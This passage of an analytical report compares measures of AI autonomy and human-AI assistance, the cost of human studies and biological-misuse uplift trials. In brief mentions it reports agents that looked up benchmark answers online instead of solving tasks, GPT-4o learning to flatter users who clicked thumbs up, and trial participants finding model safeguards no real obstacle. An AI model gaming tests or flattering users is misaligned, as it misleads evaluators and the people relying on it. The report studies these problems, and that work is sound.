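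Finally, raters should have a personal stake in the quality of the answer but no interest in which model ranks higher. A treasurer who has to sign the accounts has a reason to read them that someone trying out a chatbot for fun lacks. Arena has partly done this by studying people's real work and by letting only the person who wrote a prompt vote on the resulting video. It also filters out voters with anomalous patterns, since other researchers have shown that people can identify which model wrote an answer and vote for their favourite.

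Raters like these are harder to find, so the tester will have fewer. With 300 comparisons between two models, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the test can detect a preference of about 56 to 44 but not one much smaller. That wouldn't reliably separate first place from 22nd on Arena's November text board, but it would be enough to detect the kind of difference that should affect a purchase.

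## Checking which kind of system each measure favours

A measure can involve people and be hard to game, yet still encourage developers to build systems that don't need people. One way to check is to ask whether a fully autonomous system would get the best score. It often would, even on some measures whose supporters want to keep people involved.

### Three systems and 100 tasks

In an invented example, a person working alone succeeds on 60 of 100 similar tasks and spends 60 minutes on each. She can choose between three systems. Agent A succeeds on 80 tasks by itself and takes 2 minutes of her time per task, but it does no better if she supervises it. Assistant B succeeds on 40 by itself and on 95 with her help, which takes 25 minutes per task. Agent C attempts 80 tasks and gets 78 right. It leaves the other 20 to her, and she solves 12 of them. Her time with C averages 12 minutes over all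 100 tasks.

| Measure | Agent A | Assistant B | Agent C | Best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Unattended completion | 80% | 40% | 78% | A |
| Human minutes per task | 2 | 25 | 12 | A |
| Successes per human hour | 24 | 2.3 | 4.5 | A |
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 80% | 95% with her, 40% alone | 97.5% | C |
| Team successes | 80 | 95 | 90 | B |
| Uplift in points | 20 | 35 | 30 | B |
| Synergy in points | 0 | 35 | 12 | B |

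Each developer could truthfully advertise its own system as the best of the three. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues found with CentaurBench that the rankings of real models also change with the measure.

Which system she should buy depends on how long an undetected error takes to fix. If every failure goes unnoticed and later takes *D* minutes to fix, 100 tasks take 200 + 20*D* minutes with A, 1,200 + 10*D* with C and 2,500 + 5*D* with B. A takes the least time when *D* is below 100, C when it is between 100 and 260, and B when it is above 260.

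| Damage per error | Cheapest system |
|---|---|
| Less than 100 minutes | Agent A |
| 100 to 260 minutes | Agent C |
| More than 260 minutes | Assistant B |

These limits depend on nobody noticing the failures. Eight of C's ten failures are tasks that it handed over and she couldn't solve. If she knows she hasn't solved them, and leaving them unsolved does no harm, C has only two undetected errors. C's total time, including damage, then falls below A's once each error does more than 56 minutes of damage, and B's total never falls below C's. A tester should therefore count the failures and record whether anyone noticed each one.

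### Moving the person's work to the machine

The three systems differ both in how good their results are and in who does the work. Comparing B with a hypothetical system D isolates the second difference. D gets 95 tasks right by itself, takes no human time and can't be improved by a person. Its results match B's exactly, but the machine does the person's share of the work. A measure favours autonomy if it scores D above B, assistance if it scores D below B, and neither if it scores them equally.

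D beats B on unattended completion, human minutes and successes per human hour, which rises without limit as the hours fall to zero. The cost calculation also favours D by 2,500 minutes, however heavily errors are weighted. Verification cost favours autonomy too, because output that nobody needs to check takes the least effort to verify. Even the scoring rule for abstention favours autonomy, because a developer can always raise the score by teaching the system to answer correctly where it used to abstain.

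Both systems have a team success of 95 and an uplift of 35 points, even though D's user contributes nothing. A developer can therefore raise uplift by automating the whole task. At best, a preference leaderboard also favours neither kind of system, because voters judge the answers and not how much of the work people did.

Synergy falls from 35 points to zero when D replaces B, so it is the only measure in the table that favours assistance by this test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests another measure, the change in performance for each additional minute of human time. In the example, 41.7 hours of her time raise B's successes from 40 to 95, or 1.3 extra successes per hour. C gains 0.6 per hour, the same rate she achieves without AI, and A and D gain nothing.

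A developer can easily inflate the value of an extra human hour, though. If B's developer changed it so that it succeeded on 20 tasks alone instead of 40 but still reached 95 with help, the figure would rise to 1.8. Synergy wouldn't change, because the person alone would still outscore B alone. But C's developer could raise C's synergy from 12 to 30 by reducing its solo score from 78 to 60. The tester, not the developer, should therefore set up the AI-alone condition and try to get the best result the system can produce.

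### How much reliability autonomy requires

Reliability scores help a buyer decide whether it is acceptable to leave the person out, but they don't favour systems that do so. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as coworkers in an organization, ran each task three times and counted how many tasks a model solved in all, some or none of the runs.

| Model and effort | Always | Sometimes | Never |
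|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 36% | 45% | 19% |

For unattended use the relevant score is pass^3, the first column, where Gemini is slightly ahead of Claude. Someone who can recognise a good result and discard the rest can go by pass@3, the first two columns added together, which puts Claude ahead by 81% to 69%. (The benchmark ranks all three models joint first on both scores, so the differences may be noise.)

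Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion that would only annoy a person reviewing it becomes a real failure when it takes effect without review. They say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

This can be put in numbers. If a buyer can accept undetected errors in a share *ε* of tasks, and the reviewer catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors, the system's own success rate has to be at least

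$$p_{\min}=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-d}$$

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Success rate needed for 1% undetected errors |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 95% | 80% |

A careful reviewer makes a mediocre system usable, but an inattentive one hardly lowers the success rate the system needs. The paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if a reviewer caught errors at that rate, the system would still have to succeed 98.8% of the time. A buyer who uses the 80% requirement without measuring how many errors the reviewer catches is holding an effectively autonomous system to too low a standard.

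Rabanser and colleagues propose that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production. They also warn that developers could use good reliability scores to justify deploying a system too early. Such a threshold gives developers a reason to make systems more reliable, but once a system meets it, a manager may decide to stop paying the person who reviews its output. If the tester states the conditions of use alongside the score, for example "for use by someone who checks every output and catches at least 80% of the errors", the manager is less likely to do this by accident.

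### When the AI alone beats the team

Synergy favours assistance only while people add something. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, synergy was negative on average when the AI alone outperformed people. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out when a team can beat an AI that is more accurate than the person. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. The team can then beat the AI only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong.

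The condition becomes more demanding as the AI improves. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The team's lead over the AI is

$$(1-a)\,c-a\,s$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{s}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person must be more than four times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. That ratio must exceed 19 when the AI is 95% accurate, and 99 when it is 99% accurate. Someone who corrects 66% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers improves on the AI until its accuracy reaches about 93%. Above that, she makes the results worse, even though her judgment is as good as before.

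Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made their final decision. In three studies, the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together were more accurate than either. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the two together did not beat it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors but changed 20% of its correct answers to wrong ones. That is a ratio of 3.3, and they needed about 4.1 to beat the AI.

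Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to intervene. Their own counts point to a different explanation. When the radiologists had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they gave in only 9% of the time. When they had the wrong answer and the AI was right, they stuck to their own 84% of the time. In the other three studies without synergy, doctors gave up a right answer in about 15% of such disagreements and kept a wrong one in 59% to 66%. They lost more by trusting themselves too much than by trusting the AI too much. More encouragement to challenge the AI would probably have lowered their accuracy further, unless it also helped them recognise when they were wrong. (Most of the studies used a simulated AI, and the doctors might have treated a system they knew from daily work differently.)

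People working with an AI can do better than either does alone, even when the AI is the stronger of the two. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

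Conversation may have caused the gain. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to older experiments in which people received an AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A tester who shows people only a finished answer may therefore conclude that they add nothing, when they could have helped by asking a question. But the two datasets used different tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversation caused the gain.

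The study also shows that uplift and synergy can rank models differently. Riedl and Weidmann report an "AI Synergy" of 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but they measure it against people alone, which this report calls uplift. GPT-4o alone scored 15.5 points higher than people, so its synergy is about 8 or 9 points. Llama alone scored 39%, below people, so its synergy is the full 16. The difference in uplift could be due to chance, and the synergy estimate for GPT-4o mixes adjusted and raw scores. A developer who trusted these numbers would still choose GPT-4o for uplift and Llama for synergy, while people who wanted more right answers would choose GPT-4o.

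Synergy is therefore a poor way to compare successive models. It works better as a diagnostic for a particular task. If it is negative, the tester can try a different interface or give the person a different part of the work. If it stays negative, the person's time is probably better spent elsewhere, unless there is another reason to keep her involved.

### Rules that keep a person involved

Since most measures favour autonomy or are unaffected by it, a tester who wants an assistive system has to add a rule to the score. One option is a fixed decision point, where nothing takes effect until a person approves it. This achieves little by itself. If the person in the example spent one minute approving each of A's results, A's successes per human hour would fall from 24 to 16, still far ahead of C and B, and she would approve the same 20 errors as before.

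The tester could also require that people catch a minimum share of errors, say 80%. In the example, the person corrects at least 55 of the 60 tasks that B gets wrong alone, or 92%, so B passes. A fails because supervising it doesn't improve the results. For systems that a person oversees, Kulveit and colleagues suggest prioritising the error detection rate and whether people can keep paying attention. For systems that advise a person, they suggest looking at the quality of the person's overrides.

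C also fails, because nobody checks the 80 tasks it completes, so nobody catches the two it gets wrong. That seems harsh for a system whose own work is 97.5% accurate. C would pass a limit on undetected errors, but so would an autonomous system that made few enough of them. The tester has to decide whether the aim is to have few errors or to have a person who can find them. The second aim requires planted errors, because a good system makes too few real ones to test whether she can find them.

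A measure that credits what people learn is harder for an autonomous system to score well on, because people get no practice at a task the system does for them. A before-and-after test of unaided skill needs a control group that does the same work without AI, because practice alone improves skill. If the AI group's score rises from 60 to 63 and the control group's rises from 60 to 68, using the AI reduced learning by 5 points.

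The tester should then compute uplift against people's starting scores, because using their later unaided scores would penalise a system for teaching them. If B teaches its user enough to raise her unaided score from 60 to 66, and she still scores 95 with B, her uplift measured against the later score falls from 35 to 29.

There is some evidence that learning also helps people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies and tentatively found higher synergy when participants were told whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. These are comparisons between studies, so confirming them would require experiments that vary the feedback directly. They suggest that a test of assistance should run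 long enough, and give people enough feedback, for them to learn when the AI is wrong.

Critics can object that such rules build in the conclusion, since a test that requires a human decision can hardly show that the human is unnecessary. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Nielsen (2025) argues that human involvement already makes AI perform worse at many analytical tasks and should shrink as AI improves. A rule can also reserve the wrong part of the work for the person. Luo and colleagues report that 51% of participants in CentaurEval said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach suggested by the AI. A rule that left strategy to people and coding to the AI might have seemed natural, but it would have prevented this.

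Such a test can't show that people are needed, as the objection says. But an ordinary benchmark also has a rule about people. It allows them no time on the task, so it can't show what they would have added. Either rule is defensible if the tester gives a reason for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends working out which side has relevant information that the other lacks, and when human review is necessary. By that standard the treasurer should decide what J. Smith's £300 was for, because she knows him. She might also have to sign the accounts because the club holds her responsible for them, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than she does.

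Testers can answer much of the objection by scoring the systems with and without the rule and publishing how much time the rule adds. Suppose the rule requires a person to work on every task, which leaves only B. If each error adds 50 minutes, A would take 1,200 minutes for 100 tasks and B takes 2,750, so the rule adds about 26 hours. If each error adds 300 minutes, B takes the least time anyway and the rule adds nothing. If system D came on the market, the rule would add about 42 hours per 100 tasks, however much time each error added. Testers therefore have to recalculate the difference for each new generation of models, and anyone who insists on the rule should be able to say what the extra hours achieve.

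## Why labs run automated benchmarks instead of studies with people

Measuring uplift or checking time means paying people for their time, and a developer who trains a new version of a model every few weeks has to pay again for each one. Automated benchmarks avoid most of that cost. A lab can also train a model with the same program that marks its tests, and a bigger budget for studies with people wouldn't remove that advantage.

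### What an automated test costs

METR's time-horizon evaluation is relatively thorough. METR first adjusts its software to the new model on a small set of practice tasks, then launches about 1,000 runs on the main set. These runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for the Princeton-led *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. Newer models can cost much more to run. O'Shei cites $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2, so 1,000 runs would cost about $27,000.

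Even automated benchmarks need some human attention. When Kapoor and colleagues used a model to help search the agents' logs, they found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found leaked test data in one agent's setup and threw out its results after paying for the runs.

### How many tasks a human study needs

To compare two groups, a tester usually accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of tasks needed in each group is then about

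$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the results and *δ* is the difference the tester wants to detect. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.) A few tasks always take far longer than the rest, so testers normally work with the logarithm of the time. Suppose *σ* is 0.8 on that scale, which means that a task one standard deviation above the average takes 2.2 times as long as a typical one. A 10% saving in time is a *δ* of 0.105, so the tester needs about 930 tasks per group. At two hours a task and the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial, that costs about $560,000.

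| Saving in time to detect | Tasks per group | Cost of both groups |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3,900 | $2,340,000 |
| 10% | 930 | $560,000 |
| 20% | 210 | $126,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $24,000 |

Small studies can detect large gains. In METR's November pilot, people using Fable 5 took 45% less time than people using Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, and about 30 tasks per group would be enough to detect a gain of that size. But most of a lab's choices are between versions that differ much less.

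The same formula applies to automated tests, but each result costs far less. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two pass rates near 50% takes about 1,600 runs per model. Those runs would cost $2,900 at the Princeton price or $42,000 at the price of Fable 5.2, compared with $480,000 for people at $300 a task.

Pairing participants with themselves lowers the number. If everyone does some tasks with AI and some without, a fast worker speeds up both groups equally and the difference between people cancels out. With *ρ* for the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people,

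$$n_{\text{paired}}\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2(1-\rho)$$

If *ρ* is 0.5, the tester needs 465 tasks per group instead of 930, and the cost falls to about $280,000. If people also forecast each task's length before the coin flip, and their forecasts explain a third of the remaining variance, the tester needs only 310 tasks per group.

If a tester instead assigns each person to only one group and has everyone do ten tasks, each task adds much less information, because a slow worker tends to be slow on all ten. With the same *ρ*, the original number of tasks has to be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which brings it to about 5,100 per group and the cost to around $3 million. Pairing is clearly better where possible, but it requires people who will do half of their tasks without AI, and METR's later recruits often wouldn't.

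Most studies are far smaller than this. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups and records one result per person can reliably detect a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations. That is close to the average uplift in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, so a typical study should usually detect that people do better with AI than without it, but would usually miss the smaller gain from one model to the next.

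### Results that arrive late and don't compare

The model can also change during the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model his team was preparing to use had started refusing more requests after an update, and that they could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives an update at once, the groups stay comparable, but the result reflects a mixture of two models.

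Participants' experience with AI also changes over time. Another practitioner expected little uplift from someone who had never used generative AI, and possibly a lot from the same person six months later. If a lab repeats a study after half a year with a newer model and uplift rises from 10 points to 18, part of the rise may come from participants' greater experience. The lab can measure that part by giving the old model to some of the new participants, but it must then pay for another group and still be able to run the old model.

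Ethics review also takes time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial described below, needed an independent review board to approve its protocol and every later amendment. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that same month, too late for the participants to have used it.

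Results from different labs are hard to compare because some studies allow the control group only a web search, while others provide human experts or other software. One practitioner complained that the documents developers publish with their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week. Another pointed out that when reviewers ask for results with a second model, the researchers have to recruit a new group of people. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues can add a model to their leaderboard with one command.

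### Graders that double as training rewards

Labs would have a strong reason to prefer tasks that a program can mark even if studies with people cost a tenth as much, because the same program can mark millions of practice attempts during reinforcement learning. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that such training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

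If a training run takes a million marked attempts and each needs two hours of a person's time, the run requires two million hours of work, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. At $150 an hour, that labor costs $300 million. Hiring more people would shorten the wait only up to a point, because each round of training depends on the results of the previous one.

A lab can reduce the number of human results it needs by collecting a smaller set, training a model to predict them, and using the predictions as the reward. Developers have long done this with people's preferences between answers. But the assistant may learn to produce answers that the predictor scores highly even when they don't help people, much as GPT-4o learned to please users who clicked thumbs up. Kulveit and colleagues accept that putting people in the training loop depends on solving this problem. Developers need to know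 that a signal from usage logs measures what they think it does before they train a model to maximize it.

They don't consider it a reason to wait, because a good benchmark for teams would give developers an incentive to improve team performance in other ways, such as better software around the model or better training data. I agree, but I think the incentive would be much weaker, since a human study lets a lab choose between a handful of finished versions, while an automatic grader lets it correct the model after every attempt.

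Labs can combine automated benchmarks with studies of people, though. Suppose a study finds that treasurers catch more errors when every figure in the accounts links to the right transaction. A program can check links, so the lab can reward them in a million practice attempts without involving a treasurer. It would need people at the start, to find out which features are worth rewarding, and at the end, to find out whether treasurers still catch more errors once a model has trained on links. A program can mark some assistive measures, including pass^k and most abstention scores, without any participants, so the cost of human studies doesn't explain why labs neglect those measures.

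### Trials of biological misuse

Labs do pay for human studies when a decision depends on what people can do with a model. The clearest precedent is testing for misuse. Leading developers' risk policies require them to judge whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model's own exam results don't settle that. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher on the laboratory trial notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

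For the trial, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. In total, this was up to 24,000 hours of their time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

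*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant difference between people with and without AI on the main outcome, completing the core tasks. Four people (5.2%) completed them with AI and five (6.6%) without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the AI group did better in 16 of 17 other comparisons, though this trend was not statistically significant.

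With so few completions, the trial couldn't have ruled out a worrying effect on the main outcome. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 330 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Scale AI, which helped run the study, reports that novices with AI did better than the group with only internet access on nearly all the tasks, and better than domain experts on several. Nearly 90% of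 participants said the models' safeguards were no real obstacle.

The two trials used different people, tasks and models, so their results don't contradict each other. But an AI lab that had tested only the models would have expected a large effect. The trial of people working at a computer found one, while the laboratory trial found none on its main outcome. This is a good argument for paying for the more expensive laboratory study when the decision is about laboratory work. The laboratory trial was unusual enough that Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about what it would find.

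### Tests on live users

Developers of consumer products can also run A/B tests, in which they give two versions to different users at random and compare the results. With a million users split evenly, a developer can detect a difference of 0.006 standard deviations, so sample size is hardly an obstacle. The bigger problem is that the logs may not record the effects that matter. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update with real users and still didn't catch the model's flattery.

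One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called staged product launches an underused opportunity, since companies often can't give everybody a new model at once anyway. The maker of an accounting product could give a new model to a random half of its clubs in March and the rest in April, then compare how many of the March accounts each half later had to correct. This costs little beyond collecting the corrections, and the participants are the people who actually use the product. (Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so labs may already do more of this than they publish.)

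### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A third kind of study measures how much AI speeds up the people who build it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic needed to know this because its safety policy has a threshold for progress becoming twice as fast as before, plausibly as a result of AI automating the research. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

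Anthropic had earlier relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

The next attempt was much more serious. METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied staff surveys and internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, which would be roughly half a person-year.

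In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

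The assessment is only partly a counterexample to labs' preference for automated tests. METR drew on interviews and staff surveys, but nobody randomly assigned researchers to work with or without AI, and the published estimate of the pace of progress comes from an index of benchmark scores. Using that pace to estimate researchers' uplift requires further assumptions. Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the discovery of better methods two to three times as fast. She then assumes that discovery depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so the uplift to labour must be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at roughly 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

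The range depends heavily on labour's assumed share of discovery. It is 4 to 9 if labour counts for half, about 3 to 5 if it counts for two-thirds, and 8 to 27 if it counts for one-third. A randomized trial would be more direct, but the more a model helps people, the more output the control group loses by working without it. At an uplift of 10, a researcher who spends a week without AI loses nine-tenths of that week's output.

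This assessment was also slow to appear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment on November 5, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether shared platforms and tiers would help

Kulveit and colleagues give two answers to the objection about cost. The first is that labs and universities could share the cost by building common platforms, with standard tasks and a pool of participants, instead of starting from nothing each time. For a first test, they suggest using real bugs from open-source projects and comparing four conditions: a person alone, the AI alone, a person working with the AI in real time, and a person who hands work to the AI and returns to it later.

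Three of those conditions each need a group of people. At 210 tasks per group, enough to detect a 20% saving, each group costs about $63,000. Five labs running separate studies would pay for 15 groups, or $945,000. On a shared platform, they could share one group that works without AI and pay for 11 groups in total, or $693,000, about a quarter less. The results would also be comparable across models, which I think is worth more than the money. But the labs would have to pay most of the cost again for every new model, and the control group would soon go out of date as people's skills and ordinary tools change.

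Sharing a platform would help more with delay, because one with approved procedures and participants on call could start a study in days. Kulveit and colleagues point to clinical trials, where specialized firms recruit patients quickly, though drug companies pay those firms because they can't sell a drug without a trial. They also point to crowdsourcing, which is cheap but often doesn't supply the bookkeepers or lawyers that some tasks need.

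Their second answer is to test in tiers and keep real participants for systems close to release. If a lab makes 50 versions a year, a paired study of each at $280,000 would cost $14 million. Screening all 50 automatically at $27,000 each, then running one human study of the best new version against the current product, would cost about $1.6 million.

The human study comes last, when the lab has already made most of its design choices, so it can do little more than approve the finalist or send it back. The lab also has to trust the first tier to keep the right versions, and an ordinary benchmark would have eliminated the model that asked about unexplained payments before any treasurer tried it. A lab that wants to save money with tiers should first change its automated tests so that they no longer count a necessary question as a failure.

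## What labs, research funders and buyers could adopt

Labs could publish some assistive measures without new tests because they already have the data. Other measures require paying people to take part. The money could come from a lab, a research funder, or a company that is about to buy a system and wants to know what checking it will cost.

### What labs already publish

Labs release each major model with a *system card*, a long document about how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes two of the measures. The first uses Toolathlon, 108 tasks in which an agent works with ordinary business software. Anthropic ran each task three times and reports "Pass³ (all three trials correct)" next to the average. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

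| Model | Average success | At least one of three runs | All three runs | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 20 |

Fable 5.1 is fourth of the five on average success but joint first on succeeding every time. It also gave mixed results on half as many tasks as Opus 4.8, so its user has fewer surprises to guard against. (Only Fable 5.1 ran with its safety filters on, which ended four of its 324 runs, and a difference of one or two tasks is probably noise.)

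The second measure is the net score on AA-Omniscience ("correct minus incorrect responses"). Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 0.57. It abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score hardly changed even though its accuracy rose.

Neither result is in the card's summary table of capabilities, and many readers will get no further than that table. By default, its scores are averages over five runs, so for any pass-or-fail test that Anthropic ran itself, it could calculate pass^5 from the existing runs and add it to the table. The table already puts two numbers in one cell for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where Fable 5.1 scores 77.9 with partial credit and 41.7 for tasks completed in full.

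Launch pages are further from assistive measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) leads with feats such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Its introduction also reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly, but gives no figure. Anthropic could measure this by giving people reports written by the old and new models and timing how long they take to answer questions about the reports.

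When a test finds no failures, labs could also report how many times they ran it. In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rightly warned of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The number of runs would at least let readers estimate how high the failure rate could still be in the setting tested.

### Adding people to the system card

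Anthropic already studies people and models together to assess how dangerous a model is. For the September card, teams of a biologist and an AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done it without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a later exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

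Doing an estimated 15 eight-hour days of work in 16 hours is a 7.5-fold speed-up, but the 15 days are a guess. Graders were also judging different work when they gave the earlier estimate of 8.4 days, so part of the increase may come from more ambitious plans. Adding a group that works without the model would replace the guess with a measurement. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, so control groups of the same size, working 16 hours per person, would work about 512 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $77,000.

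The same design would work for tasks that customers pay for. A lab has a commercial reason to try it, because a true claim that bookkeepers finish in a third of the time with its system is a better sales pitch than a benchmark score.

Review time is cheaper to measure than uplift, because nobody has to do the whole task or work without AI. Suppose qualified reviewers spend an average of half an hour on each of 100 outputs from a lab's new model and 100 from its old one, without knowing which is which. Their time costs $15,000. If review times vary as much as task times did in the earlier cost example, the lab could detect a reduction in review time of about 27%.

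Some of the outputs should contain planted errors, to check whether reviewers got faster by reading less carefully. The reviewers' expertise also matters. Anthropic observed in its biology and chemistry exercises that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. Anthropic didn't count the errors caught, but a lab that did could tell customers how much expertise they need to use the model safely, even if the result might be unfavorable to the lab.

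Outside testers could do this work if customers don't trust a lab to run it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has sections on independent external testing, so only the question being tested would be new.

### What made ImageNet work

Research funders don't compete on leaderboards, so they can pay for a measure of how well AI systems assist people before any lab wants one. Getting researchers to care about it is harder.

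ImageNet, an annual contest that began in 2010, is probably the best-known benchmark to have redirected a field. Programs classified photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto got about 15% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Within about two years, nearly all the leading entries were neural networks of the same kind.

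The Toronto entry was clearly far ahead, and older methods had left plenty of room to improve. The test was also cheap to repeat because the organizers had already paid crowdworkers to label the photographs, and a program could mark any number of entries.

A contest for teams of people and AI could provide a ranking and leave room for improvement. In CentaurEval, people with Copilot still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. At $63,000 per group of participants, running one group for each of ten models a year, plus two groups without AI, would cost about $760,000. A large foundation could afford that, but a doctoral student still couldn't test an idea and see a score the next day, as was possible with ImageNet.

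An organizer could offer a prize for the simulated users that best predict how much AI models help people. It would time six groups of people on the same kinds of task, five with a different model each and one without AI, keep the results secret, and ask entrants to predict them. The six groups would cost about $380,000, and a program could then score every prediction. Labs could use the winning simulated user to screen new versions of their models.

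Each entrant should get only one attempt to predict the secret results, and the winner should also have to predict how well people do with a newer model before receiving the prize money. Even then, someone would have to collect new data every year or so.

### The Stanford project and who pays for this work

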